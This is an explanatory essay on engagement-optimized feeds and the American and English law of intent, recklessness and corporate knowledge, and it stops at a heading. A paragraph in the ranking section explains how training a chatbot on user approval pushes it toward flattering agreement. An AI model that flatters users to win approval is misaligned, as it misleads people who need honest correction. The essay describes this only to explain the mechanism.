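# Intent, recklessness and corporate knowledge when optimizing for engagement causes harm

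## How an engagement objective works and how law grades fault

Engagement optimization means designing software to increase measurable user behaviour, such as clicks, comments, viewing time and return visits. Social media companies use it to decide which posts appear in a feed and in what order. Some chatbot developers use a version of it to shape how a chatbot answers. The *engagement objective* is the number, computed from user behaviour, that engineers train the software to raise. Some of these systems also have effects that the objective doesn't specify. For example, a feed tuned for comments may fill with insults, and a chatbot tuned for approval may flatter a person who needs correcting.

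When someone causes harm while pursuing something else, lawyers ask whether the person aimed at the harm, knew it would follow, saw the risk and went ahead, or missed what a careful person would have noticed. These categories developed around individuals, such as a driver or a man with a gun, whose acts and their results are close together. An engagement objective puts a statistical model between the decision and the harm, and a large company divides the decision among many employees. In 2026, American courts had to apply the old categories to these facts in cases over social media.

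### From logged behaviour to a ranked feed

A company that runs a feed wants advertising revenue and users who return, but neither goal helps much when software must choose the next post for one person. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan explains that the software optimizes for engagement instead. He defines engagement as any score that depends only on the user's moment-to-moment actions, so every post in every feed yields feedback. Engagement is therefore a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that engineers optimize in place of what they care about.

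Proxies such as clicks diverge from what they are meant to measure. YouTube ranked videos by the chance of a click until 2012, then switched to expected watch time after misleading thumbnails became widespread. On Twitter, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement algorithm picked for them. An app could ask people after each item whether they liked it, but a Knight First Amendment Institute paper that compares feeds with cars identified no platform that does.

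The *ranking system*, the software that predicts responses and orders the items, comes out of a loop with six steps:

1. The company logs behaviour: what each user saw, clicked, answered, watched or scrolled past.
2. Engineers train a model on that log to predict, for a given user and a given post, the probability of each kind of response. Roughly, the model looks at how similar users reacted to similar posts.
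3. Somebody at the company gives each kind of response a weight. The software multiplies each predicted probability by its weight and adds up the products.
4. The software sorts the posts by this score and makes some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen.
5. Engineers show a new version to a random sample of live users and compare them with a control group. This is an A/B test.
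6. The company keeps the version that does better on its chosen measures. Reactions to the new feed enter the log, and the loop starts again.

X, formerly Twitter, has published enough of its code for outsiders to see the actual weights it has used to rank tweets. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* called the 2023 release the first time a major platform had disclosed its engagement formula. According to Li and Gao's *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), that system gathered about 1,500 candidate tweets per request, filtered them, and predicted how the user would respond to the rest. It then scored each tweet by giving a predicted reply a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. X had reduced the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026.

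Li and Gao also draw a distinction that matters for fault: the model predicts how users will react, while the platform decides how much each reaction counts. A large weight does not necessarily show what a company values, however. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk through the August code, suggests that some weights are large because replies are much rarer than likes, so a reply needs a bigger weight for its small predicted probability to noticeably affect the score.

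### A ranker small enough to check by hand

Take an invented ranker that predicts only two things:

score = P(click) + 5 × P(comment)

Two posts compete for the top of one user's feed. The first is calm, the second insults somebody.

| Post | P(click) | P(comment) | Score with weight 5 | Score with weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Insulting | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

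With the comment weight at 5, the insulting post ranks first, although the user is less likely to click on it. The formula has no term for insults, but the model was trained on a log of people replying to them, so it predicts more replies. The insulting post ranks above the calm one only when the weight *w* is greater than 1.25, the value at which the calm post's score, 0.20 + 0.01*w*, equals the insulting post's, 0.15 + 0.05*w*.

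The team then runs an A/B test, showing 1,000 users only the top post from the version with weight 1 and another 1,000 only the top post from the version with weight 5. If the predictions are right, the first group produces 200 clicks and 10 comments, and the second produces 150 clicks and 50 comments. If the team has chosen comments as its measure of success, the second version wins with five times as many, and the team releases it to everyone. The test report will contain these four numbers, but nothing about insults unless someone on the team reads the posts.

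Facebook's history is similar, with more at stake. In 2018 the company began ranking posts by "meaningful social interactions", a weighted sum of this kind, saying it aimed to show people more from friends and family. Narayanan pieced the details together from leaked documents. A reshare counted 30 times as much as a like. In 2019 Facebook noticed that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. The weight on comments stayed high. Narayanan suspects that this favoured divisive posts, which reliably draw comments, though he adds that outsiders can't be sure without more documents.

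He also gives an example of what "keep the winner" can mean. Facebook built a model to demote posts that users had called "bad for the world". The first version worked, but people opened the app less often, so the company deployed a weaker one.

A heavy weight on comments does not necessarily do damage. Li and Gao class replies as a thoughtful response, because a reply takes reading and writing, and their data on X give this some support. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement for tweets linking to low-credibility sources and 46.4% for those linking to high-credibility ones. So the same weight could rank unreliable news lower and quarrels higher, and judging its effect requires looking at what the feed serves as well as at the formula.

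Commentators disagree about how much of this engineers control. Narayanan thinks they have very little control over the effects, because they manage an enormously complex system through a handful of settings. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute paper on feeds and cars, companies portray their algorithms as great beasts they can barely steer, which lets them take credit for the good results and avoid responsibility for the bad. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the formula is easy to describe and change, while its effects on millions of people are hard to predict. Most of the law of fault is concerned with those effects and what someone at the company foresaw about them.

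A chatbot trained on user ratings has the same structure. The developer logs which answers users marked with a thumbs-up, or which of two answers they preferred. Engineers train a second model, usually called a reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher predicted ratings, test the new version on live users and keep it if the numbers improve. Approval is a proxy for helpfulness, which is what the developer cares about. Suppose users approve of 70% of the answers that agree with them and 50% of the answers that correct them. Training on approval will then push the chatbot towards agreement, even though its code contains no instruction to flatter. Unlike a feed, which chooses among posts that other people wrote, a chatbot composes any harmful sentence itself.

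### Four grades of fault, and a wider kind of intent

The standard American definitions of the four grades of fault come from section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The code is not itself law. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (2022), a law review article, says the code's culpability provisions have influenced American criminal law more than any other part of it. New Hampshire is one state that enacted the four grades, as the New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* shows.

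For the result of someone's conduct, the grades run as follows:

- **Purpose**: it is the person's "conscious object" to cause the result.
- **Knowledge**: the person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow. Wanting it is unnecessary.
- **Recklessness**: the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result, and doing so is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in that situation.
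- **Negligence**: the person should have been aware of such a risk and was not, and the failure to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care.

Recklessness differs from negligence in that a reckless person was aware of the risk. Negligence is easier to prove in an ordinary civil suit than under the Code, because the plaintiff only has to show a failure to take reasonable care, not a gross failure.

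Under the *Model Penal Code*, fault attaches separately to each material element of an offence, so a person can act purposely as to the conduct and only negligently as to its result. Proof of a higher grade always satisfies a lower one. Where a statute names no mental state, the prosecution must show at least recklessness. "Intentionally" means only "purposely". A person knows that a fact exists if they are aware of a high probability that it does, unless they actually believe it does not. This rule bears on *wilful blindness*, the deliberate avoidance of confirming what one believes is probably true. By its wording, the rule covers only existing facts, so knowledge of a future result still requires practical certainty.

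Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, uses "intent" more broadly. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of the field, a person intends a consequence if he acts with the purpose of producing it or with the knowledge that it is substantially certain to result. A casebook from CALI, a publisher of open legal textbooks, reprints this definition. Intent in tort therefore covers roughly what the Code splits into purpose and knowledge, and a person can intend a harm that he never wanted.

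The classic illustration is *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955), which appears in Open Casebook's *Liability for Intentionally Inflicted Harm*. Brian Dailey, aged five, moved a garden chair just as Ruth Garratt was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge accepted that the boy had not meant to hurt her. The Supreme Court of Washington still sent the case back, because the judge had not decided whether Brian knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. That knowledge would be enough to establish the intent required for battery.

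The Restatement's commentary would limit the substantial-certainty test to harm that the defendant knows will strike a particular person or someone in a small, localized group. The chair case fits that limit because it had one victim, in plain view. A developer who puts up a tall building can be nearly sure that some worker will be hurt, yet does not intend the injury. A feed with a hundred million users looks more like the building project than the chair case, because its users are not a small, localized group.

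### One engineer ships the ranker

Suppose an engineer sets the comment weight at 5 and ships the invented ranker. Some months later, a user targeted by the insulting posts suffers a psychological injury serious enough to bring to court. The engineer shipped the software deliberately, which establishes her state of mind about the conduct but not about the injury. Her state of mind about the injury depends on facts outside the code.

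On the bare facts, she wanted comments and had no purpose to injure. Suppose, though, that she had written in an email that people comment when they are furious and the feed should therefore make them furious. Provoking people would then be her chosen means, and people ordinarily aim at the means they choose as well as the end. A court could find that she purposely put insults in front of users. But a user's breakdown adds nothing to the comment count, so a finding of purpose as to the injury would still require evidence that she wanted somebody hurt.

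A similar division applies to knowledge. Once she has seen the table above, she knows from the arithmetic that the insulting post will outrank the calm one. It is much harder to say whether she knows that an injury will follow. She plainly does not know this about any one user, but across a hundred million users it may be close to certain that someone will come to harm. Much of the argument over engagement systems is about whether certainty that some unidentified person will be harmed counts as knowledge. The text of section 2.02 leaves this open, though the tort commentary suggests that such certainty is not enough.

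To illustrate recklessness, suppose a colleague sends the engineer a sample of the top-ranked posts before launch, notes that most are abusive, and mentions that two people in the test group have complained of harassment. If she reads this and launches anyway, she is aware of a risk. Whether the risk was substantial depends on how likely and how grave the injury was. Whether it was unjustifiable depends on what taking it gained and what a safer choice would have sacrificed. On the test figures above, returning to a weight of 1 would have lost 40 comments per thousand users and gained 50 clicks. That is a weak justification for a serious injury, but a jury would still have to find her decision a gross departure from how a law-abiding engineer would have acted.

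The software, including the exact weight, is the same in every version of the story. If there is again no colleague and the engineer looked only at the dashboard, she cannot have consciously disregarded the risk, because it never crossed her mind. She may still be negligent if a reasonable engineer would have read a few dozen of the posts before sending them to everybody.

### How a company comes to have a state of mind

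Plaintiffs and prosecutors usually pursue the company rather than the engineer, but a company has no mind to examine. The *Model Penal Code* defines "person" to include a corporation where relevant. This definition allows a corporation to be a defendant but does not cover how it could know anything. For that, courts use rules of *attribution* to determine whose acts and thoughts count as the company's.

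The main American rule is *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". It makes an employer liable in a damages suit for wrongs an employee commits within the scope of the job, even if the employer was careful. The US Supreme Court accepted the same principle for federal crimes in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909), a case about illegal rebates to shippers. Federal courts generally attribute an employee's act and mental state to the company if the employee acted within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company.

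The engineer easily meets this test because setting weights is her job and more comments benefit her employer. If she was reckless, so was the company, even if no manager knew. Instructions to the contrary may not protect the company either. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld the company's conviction even though a purchasing agent had broken antitrust law against company policy and his manager's orders.

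Other rules require fault at a more senior level. For most serious crimes, section 2.07 of the Code would require that the board or a "high managerial agent" authorized the offence or recklessly tolerated it. California has a similar requirement for punitive damages, the extra sum that punishes a defendant. An officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorized or ratified the misconduct, or have known in advance that the employee was unfit. Under such rules the engineer's recklessness is not enough by itself, so lawyers look for anyone above her who saw the colleague's message.

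The law can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company when the employee did nothing wrong. Agency law generally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn when the fact is material to their duties. This rule is easy to apply when one employee knows all the relevant facts. But an engineer may know the weight, an analyst the test results and a support worker the complaints. Whether a court may combine what they know is the subject of a separate and disputed doctrine, *collective knowledge*.

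### What each kind of case must prove, and two shields

A criminal prosecutor has the hardest task, because she must find an offence that fits the harm and then prove every element of it, including the mental state, beyond reasonable doubt.

In a civil-penalty case, a government agency or state attorney general seeks money for the government, usually under a consumer protection statute. The case must ordinarily be proved by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not. The company's mental state often matters more to the penalty than to whether it broke the law. Under the Federal Trade Commission Act, for example, a company can engage in a deceptive practice without knowing that the practice is deceptive. But to collect a penalty for breaking one of its trade rules, the Commission must show that the company knew the practice was deceptive and prohibited, or that the circumstances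 fairly imply it knew. Because this knowledge concerns the practice, the Commission may never have to show that anyone at the company foresaw a particular user's injury.

A private plaintiff suing for damages also needs only a preponderance of the evidence, and negligence is often enough, but she must prove that the defendant's conduct caused her own injury. Punitive damages require more than negligence, and in California she must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. Malice there includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety, which is close to an aggravated form of recklessness. The same facts about the ranker could therefore support compensation but not punitive damages, still less a criminal conviction.

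Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) can end a case before a court reaches the question of fault. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, though it does not block federal criminal prosecutions. Where it applies, the service's knowledge makes no difference. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the service was not liable for a defamatory post even if it had been notified of it. Courts have split over whether the protection extends to a platform's own choice of what to recommend. A federal appeals court applied it to recommendations in *Force v. Facebook* (2019), but another declined to in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024). The statute is difficult to apply to a chatbot's answers because it is hard to say who else provided them.

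When the government punishes speech, the First Amendment can require a minimum mental state. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state must prove at least recklessness to convict someone of making threats. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its content standards. The majority expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds whose algorithms respond only to how users behave online, which describes the two-term ranker above almost exactly.

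## The case that a harm nobody specified was not intended

When a user is harmed by software trained to maximize engagement, the company can argue that it wanted people to use the product and did not intend to hurt anyone. Meta made this argument when American states brought it to trial in August 2026, denying that it had intentionally sought to addict children, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Rejects Claims It Sought to Hook Kids to Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

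The defence argues that the company was trying to increase clicks, comments or minutes spent on the app, and that injuring users was no part of that objective. An injury may even work against it, since a user who quits the app in distress stops adding to the total. The software runs the same calculation on a recipe, a football clip and an insult. The injury also depends on the choices of people the company does not control, including the user who writes the insult and the one who keeps reading.

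Meta's lawyers made a version of this argument in *Hartford Casualty Insurance Co. v. Instagram, LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court case between the company and its insurers. They said Meta had not intended its design choices to lead to addiction or depression. Even if Meta was aware of potential risks, they added, general awareness of risk differs from awareness that harm is practically certain, a distinction they took from California asbestos litigation. They also said Meta had not anticipated that other people's posts would lead to eating disorders or self-harm. Separately, Meta disputes that the science shows its platforms cause such harms.

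The defence works better for injuries such as depression, which adds nothing to viewing time, than for compulsive scrolling, which adds to the viewing time the company measures. That compulsion may be a side effect of raising viewing time or the means of raising it, depending on the test for what counts as a means.

### Intended means and foreseen side effects

The moral idea behind the defence is the *doctrine of double effect*, which Catholic theologians developed from Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. It applies to an act with one good effect and one bad effect. In its usual form, the doctrine permits the act on four conditions:

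1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The person aims at the good effect and does not aim at the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the person gets the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

Philosophers usually explain the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it with two bomber pilots. One destroys an arms factory, knowing that the blast will kill the families next door. The other bombs families so that the survivors will press their government to surrender. Both raids kill the same number of people. But the first pilot's raid would still have succeeded if the houses by the factory had been empty, while the second pilot's could not have succeeded without the deaths. The engineer who set the comment weight at 5 resembles the first pilot in this respect, because the comments would still have come in if no user had suffered.

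American courts also distinguish intended harm from foreseen harm in some fields. In *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), the Supreme Court upheld New York's ban on assisted suicide, although the state allowed doctors to give pain relief that might hasten death. It reasoned that a doctor who gives such drugs may intend only to ease pain. *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979) helps a company more. Massachusetts gave military veterans an absolute preference for many civil service jobs when more than 98% of its veterans were men. Legislators almost certainly foresaw that this would disadvantage women. The Court still found no discriminatory purpose, because such a purpose requires acting at least partly "because of" the harm and not merely "in spite of" it. *Feeney* concerns the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so it doesn't bind a court hearing an injury claim, but it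 shows that judges can accept that a harm was foreseen without finding that anyone intended it.

Double effect does not fully clear a company, however. Under the fourth condition, the first pilot may not flatten a town to destroy one truck. A company that proves the injury was a side effect must still show that the extra comments justified it. Courts considering recklessness ask a similar question when they decide whether a risk was unjustifiable. The doctrine also fits the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of purpose much better than it fits the wider notion of intent in tort law.

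Some philosophers reject the distinction between intended and foreseen harm when assigning responsibility. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that a person should count as intending every consequence he foresees as certain or probable. If a court took that view, the engineer's good aim would not help her, and the case would depend on what she foresaw.

### The Supreme Court on helping somebody else's wrong

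Three recent Supreme Court decisions seem to favour the companies strongly. All three reject the idea that a business takes part in a wrong merely by supplying a general product to people it knows will misuse it.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman killed 39 people on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS). One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal statute that covers anyone who aids and abets international terrorism by knowingly providing substantial assistance. The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS recruited and raised money on their platforms, removed too few of its posts, and recommended its content to users likely to be interested.

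A unanimous Court rejected the claim. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious, voluntary and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing. The recommendation algorithms were "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any post, including those from ISIS, with any user likely to view it. Once the systems were running, the companies had at most stood back and watched. The platforms' connection to this attack was also weak, since the family did not allege that ISIS had used them to plan it.

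In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government sued American gun makers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most suits over criminal misuse of their products, with an exception for those who knowingly violate gun laws. Mexico invoked the exception, alleging that the makers had aided illegal sales by continuing to sell guns into the same distribution system while knowing that some dealers supplied traffickers.

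Justice Elena Kagan, again for a unanimous Court, found this insufficient. To aid a crime, a person must take part in it, want it to happen and try to make it succeed. A manufacturer that knows some of its goods will end up with criminals, and does little about it, is indifferent to the crimes. Mexico also pointed to the manufacturers' military-style rifles and pistols with Spanish names. The Court answered that many law-abiding people like those guns too.

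*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on March 25, 2026, goes furthest on knowledge. Cox sells internet access, and some of its customers used it to pirate music. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the music companies relied on more than 163,000 infringement notices. They argued that Cox knowingly kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees, while cutting off customers who didn't pay. A jury awarded $1 billion.

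The Supreme Court reversed the finding that Cox had contributed to its customers' infringement. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* quotes the holding that a provider is liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement". A copyright owner can prove this intent by showing that the provider affirmatively induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Continuing to serve known infringers is not enough. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes the ruling as upending decades of lower-court decisions that had accepted knowledge as a basis for liability.

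All the Justices agreed that Cox should win, but they disagreed about the rule. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor, concurring, would have kept the older material contribution test and left room for other forms of liability for someone else's infringement.

### A company's own design

*Cox* resembles the social media cases in that a business had specific warnings and a financial reason to ignore them, and the Court still found no intent. It differs in that the plaintiff wanted to hold a supplier responsible for a wrong somebody else had committed, since Cox's customers did the copying. The same was true in *Taamneh*, where a terrorist did the killing, and in *Smith & Wesson*, where dealers made the illegal sales. Requiring a shared aim protects ordinary suppliers, such as a telephone company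 whose lines carry a fraudster's calls, from answering for everything their customers do.

A plaintiff who blames the company's own design makes a different claim. Suppose the user injured by the insulting posts brings two claims against the platform. The first is that it aided her harasser. *Taamneh* is a serious obstacle to that claim, because she would have to show that the platform culpably took part in the harassment. The second is that a careful company would not have shipped a ranker that lifts abuse to the top of the feed. That is a negligence claim about the company's own conduct, and she can win it without showing that anyone there wanted the harasser to succeed. When a teenager can't stop scrolling through harmless videos, there may be no other wrongdoer for the company to have aided.

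The holdings of the three cases therefore do not carry over to design claims, although some of the reasoning is useful as evidence. If a plaintiff alleges that a company set out to promote insults, the company can fairly reply that its formula has no term for insults. That reply is weaker once the company has looked at the results. In the two-post ranker, the code treats both posts alike, but someone chose the weight that puts the insulting one first. A company that tests new weights on live users and keeps those that perform best is also doing more than watching, even if it never singles out a kind of content.

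### An insurance dispute over the word "accident"

*Hartford* was an unusual test of the argument that the harm was an unwanted side effect, because Meta needed that argument to get its legal bills paid. Companies in the Hartford and Chubb insurance groups had covered Facebook or Instagram at various times between 2004 and 2023. Meta asked them to pay for its defence against the social media suits. By then there were about 3,400 complaints on behalf of children, about 1,700 from school districts and local governments, and claims by 43 states. The insurers refused most of the requests and asked the Delaware court to declare that they owed no defence.

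An insurer's duty to defend (pay for the lawyers) is separate from its duty to indemnify (pay a judgment or settlement). The duty to defend is much easier to trigger. Under California law, which both sides accepted, the insured company needs to show only that a claim might fall within the policy, and the insurer must show that it cannot. These policies covered injury from an "occurrence", which the parties agreed meant an accident.

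On February 27, 2026, Judge Sheldon Rennie ruled for the insurers, applying a two-step test. He first asked whether the people suing Meta had alleged anything other than strictly deliberate conduct. Because they had not, he then asked whether they had alleged some additional, unexpected, independent and unforeseen happening that produced the damage, and he found that they had not.

The first step concerns the act, regardless of what the person hoped would result. One of the California cases that Rennie relied on involved a landowner who hired contractors to cut down trees on land that turned out to be her neighbour's. She honestly thought the land was hers and meant the neighbour no harm. The court still found no accident, because she had intended the trees to be cut down. Damage caused by a contractor dropping a chainsaw might have counted as an accident.

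In *Model Penal Code* terms, this part of the test requires purpose as to conduct, not as to result. The engineer satisfies it by shipping the ranker, whatever she wanted or expected to happen.

Rennie recognized a tension in the California cases, which treat subjective intent as irrelevant but look at the insured's purpose to decide whether its conduct was deliberate. In a footnote, he tried to reconcile the two by describing purpose as something like an "undeniable, high-level motive", such as selling guns or cutting trees. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Court Holds That Insurers Have No Duty To Defend* (2026) prominently features this passage in its account of the decision. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's motive was to maximize engagement.

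A company using this defence says that it aimed at engagement, not at the harm, but Rennie treated the aim of engagement as the reason Meta's alleged conduct was deliberate and outside the policy. He said that Meta would have needed to identify something truly inadvertent, comparable to a misprint in an advertisement. For a ranking system, an equivalent might be an engineer accidentally typing a weight of 5 instead of 0.5. When a system optimizes the number its designers chose, in the way they planned, the harm will rarely look like an accident at this step, even if they did not want the side effects.

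### Whether the injuries were a surprise

The second step does consider the harm, but only to decide whether it happened by chance. Rennie drew on a case in which a contractor laid carpet tiles over a floor, knowing that moisture posed a risk but underestimating it. Because the contractor knew of the risk, the resulting damage was not an accident. Rennie likewise concluded that, on the plaintiffs' account, it was not "mere fortuity" that platforms aimed at young people and designed to maximize engagement would leave some children addicted or otherwise harmed.

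Meta replied that other people had written the harmful posts. It relied on a California Supreme Court decision about a construction company that had hired an employee who then sexually assaulted a child. From the employer's point of view, the assault was independent and unforeseen, so the negligent hiring could count as an insurable occurrence. Rennie thought Meta's position was closer to that of an opioid distributor that had blamed doctors, pharmacists and users for addiction. A federal appeals court had called the part those groups played "functionally inevitable". On the plaintiffs' account, the platforms were built to deliver other people's posts by algorithm, so the arrival of engaging but harmful posts was no surprise.

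This reasoning doesn't have to conflict with *Taamneh*, where the posts of third parties helped the companies avoid liability. The Supreme Court considered whether the companies had taken part in a terrorist's wrongdoing, while Rennie considered whether the alleged injuries were unexpected. A company can fully expect its users to post harmful material without taking part in what they do.

Rennie's standard is also lower than knowledge. A harm can be foreseeable, or even foreseen, and still be far from practically certain. Meta used its asbestos argument to try to make the insurers prove something like practical certainty, but Rennie did not require it. The ruling is therefore very little help to a plaintiff who wants to prove knowing harm.

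### Negligence without an accident

Many of the plaintiffs had accused Meta of negligence, and Meta argued that liability insurance is meant to cover negligence. Judge Rennie looked at the alleged conduct rather than the name of the claim. Someone can act deliberately and still be careless, as the landowner was when she had the trees cut without establishing whose they were. Her neighbour could sue for negligence, but her insurer still owed her no defence. Rennie read the allegation that Meta "should have known" of the danger in the same way, as describing a foreseeable risk of something Meta had chosen to do.

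After a Los Angeles jury found Meta negligent in March 2026, Meta asked Judge Rennie of the Delaware Superior Court to reconsider his earlier ruling, arguing that the verdict proved a reasonable jury could regard its conduct as accidental. Rennie refused in his *Order Denying Defendants Meta Platforms, Inc. and Instagram LLC's Motion for Reargument* (2026), dated May 13. He wrote that under California law a company can be liable for negligence without triggering insurance coverage for accidents, and he took no position on whether the jury had thought Meta's conduct accidental.

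Lawyers for policyholders dislike the result. Malone and O'Neill (2026), in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*, call it "potentially troubling". Tae Andrews, another policyholder lawyer, told Insurance Journal's *Meta Loses Insurance for Defense in Major Social Media Addiction Litigation* (2026) that it continues a trend in Delaware of hollowing out the duty to defend. These lawyers have an interest in broad coverage, but their concern has some merit. Negligence claims ordinarily require foreseeable harm. If foreseeable harm from a deliberate business decision is never an accident, a policy that covers accidents won't cover a large share of the negligence claims a company faces over its designs.

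### What the judge left open, and the appeal

Rennie decided all this without hearing evidence about how Meta designed its platforms. An insurer needs to know at the start of a lawsuit whether it must pay for the defence, so the court compares the policy with the complaints and any relevant facts the insurer knew when the company asked for cover. Meta, which said it was fighting a "two-front war", wanted him to wait. California courts pause an insurance case when it would require findings on facts also disputed in the underlying suits, because the insurer could otherwise help to prove the case against its own customer. Rennie answered that he was making no factual findings and that Meta's actual intent "remains fully unresolved". *Hartford* therefore did not find that Meta meant to addict children, or that it designed its platforms as the plaintiffs allege.

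Meta's main complaint about the February opinion was that the judge had wrongly treated it as conceding that it deliberately developed its platforms to maximize engagement. In the May order, the Delaware Superior Court denied making any such finding and said that Meta had conceded only what the plaintiffs alleged. Meta had some reason to object. The judge had written in February that Meta "concedes that the conduct at issue is its intentional design" of features aimed at maximizing engagement. The courtroom remark he cited was narrower. Counsel had said that Meta created an app which, the plaintiffs allege, causes harm through its negligence. The May order is the safer guide to what the judge decided.

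Some plaintiffs say that Meta negligently failed to tell users about the risks. Rennie treated these claims as part of the same deliberate conduct, but said in a footnote that a failure to warn could in principle support a separate kind of negligence. Meta had not argued the two kinds of claim separately. Forgetting to pass on a colleague's warning, as an engineer might, does seem closer to the dropped chainsaw than choosing a weight does.

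The May order entered a partial final judgment so that Meta could appeal immediately. That judgment did not cover Chubb's claim to recover defence costs it had already paid. On June 11, 2026, Meta asked the Delaware Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Appeals Social Media Addiction Liability Insurance Ruling* (2026). The appeal concerns the duty to defend, so losing it would not by itself decide whether the insurers must contribute to a judgment or settlement.

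California's own courts may also take up the issue. Google has a similar dispute with the insurer AIG over thousands of suits alleging harm to minors, and sued in California 16 days before AIG sued in Delaware. Santiago (2026) reports in *Google steers social media coverage dispute with AIG to California* that a Delaware court put AIG's case on hold in September 2026 in deference to the California one.

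## The case that continuing after learning of the harm is knowing harm

A company can know that its product will hurt people without wanting it to, so proof that it never aimed to hurt anyone doesn't answer a charge that it hurt them knowingly. That charge is usually weak on the day of release, when the engineer who sets the comment weight at 5 has a prediction about comments and perhaps a worry about insults. Six months later she may also have complaints, survey answers and a comparison between users who got the new feed and users who kept the old one. Suppose the comparison shows that the new feed injures people, and the company keeps the weight at 5 because comments are up. Ignorance may excuse the injuries of the first six months, but it is much harder to see how it excuses later ones, since the company now has its own measurement of the weight's effects and can change the weight at any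 time.

American nuisance law, which covers interference such as smoke, noise and polluted water, already has a rule like this. It appears in a comment to section 825 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's earlier summary of tort law. The first instance of a continuing or recurring interference may be unintentional, but if the person responsible learns that his conduct is causing it and carries on, the further interference is intentional.

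Depression is harder to trace to a source than soot on a window sill because it has many possible causes. A plaintiff applying this reasoning to a feed must therefore show that the company learned its feed was causing injuries, not merely that unhappy people scroll more. She must also show that the company was nearly certain that more injuries would follow.

### How close to certain

*Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining* (1985) supports the argument that continuing after learning of the harm is knowing harm. A copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, had emitted arsenic and cadmium from a tall chimney for decades, and some of the particles landed on property about four miles away. The landowners sued for trespass, which requires intent. The company did not want to deposit metal on anyone's land, but the Supreme Court of Washington held that it had the necessary intent because it knew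 what the chimney was emitting and had to know that the particles would settle somewhere.

The company in *Bradley* was certain that particles would land on property, which is the kind of intrusion trespass covers. The court did not have to decide whether the company was certain that anyone would fall ill. In the example of the two posts, the engineer is likewise certain only about what reaches users.

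Workers in New Jersey can't ordinarily sue their employer over an accident, but *Laidlow v. Hariton Machinery* (2002) applied an exception for employers who were substantially certain that someone would be hurt. Rudolph Laidlow's employer had kept the safety guard on a rolling mill tied up for more than a decade, lowering it only when government inspectors came. Workers had reported near misses. After the machine crushed Laidlow's hand, the state's supreme court held that a jury could find substantial certainty, although only a handful of people worked at the machine. The court counted against the employer both its decision to carry on after the near misses and its deception of the inspectors.

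English criminal law uses the term *virtual certainty*, as in *R v Woollin* (1998), where a father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son, who hit a hard surface and died of a fractured skull. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury, and the prosecution did not claim he wanted either. The trial judge told the jury that they could infer intention if the father must have realized there was a substantial risk of serious injury. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that substantial risk was too low a standard and substituted a conviction for manslaughter. Where a simple instruction on intention is not enough, jurors may find intention only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that the defendant appreciated this.

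*Woollin* does not quite equate foresight of a virtual certainty with intention. In *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003), the Court of Appeal treated such foresight as evidence from which a jury may find intention, though it saw very little difference between that and treating the foresight as intention itself.

The usual illustration is a man who puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on his cargo. The crew's deaths add nothing to his claim, and he would be glad if they all survived, but a jury could still convict him of murder. Similarly, if a company was virtually certain that a user would have a breakdown, it doesn't help the company much to say that the breakdown adds nothing to viewing time.

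That condition is hard to meet. An internal memo warning that a feed may harm some teenagers shows awareness of a risk, perhaps a substantial one. The trial judge in *Woollin* treated awareness of a substantial risk as enough for intention, but the House of Lords held that it was not.

### Arranging not to know

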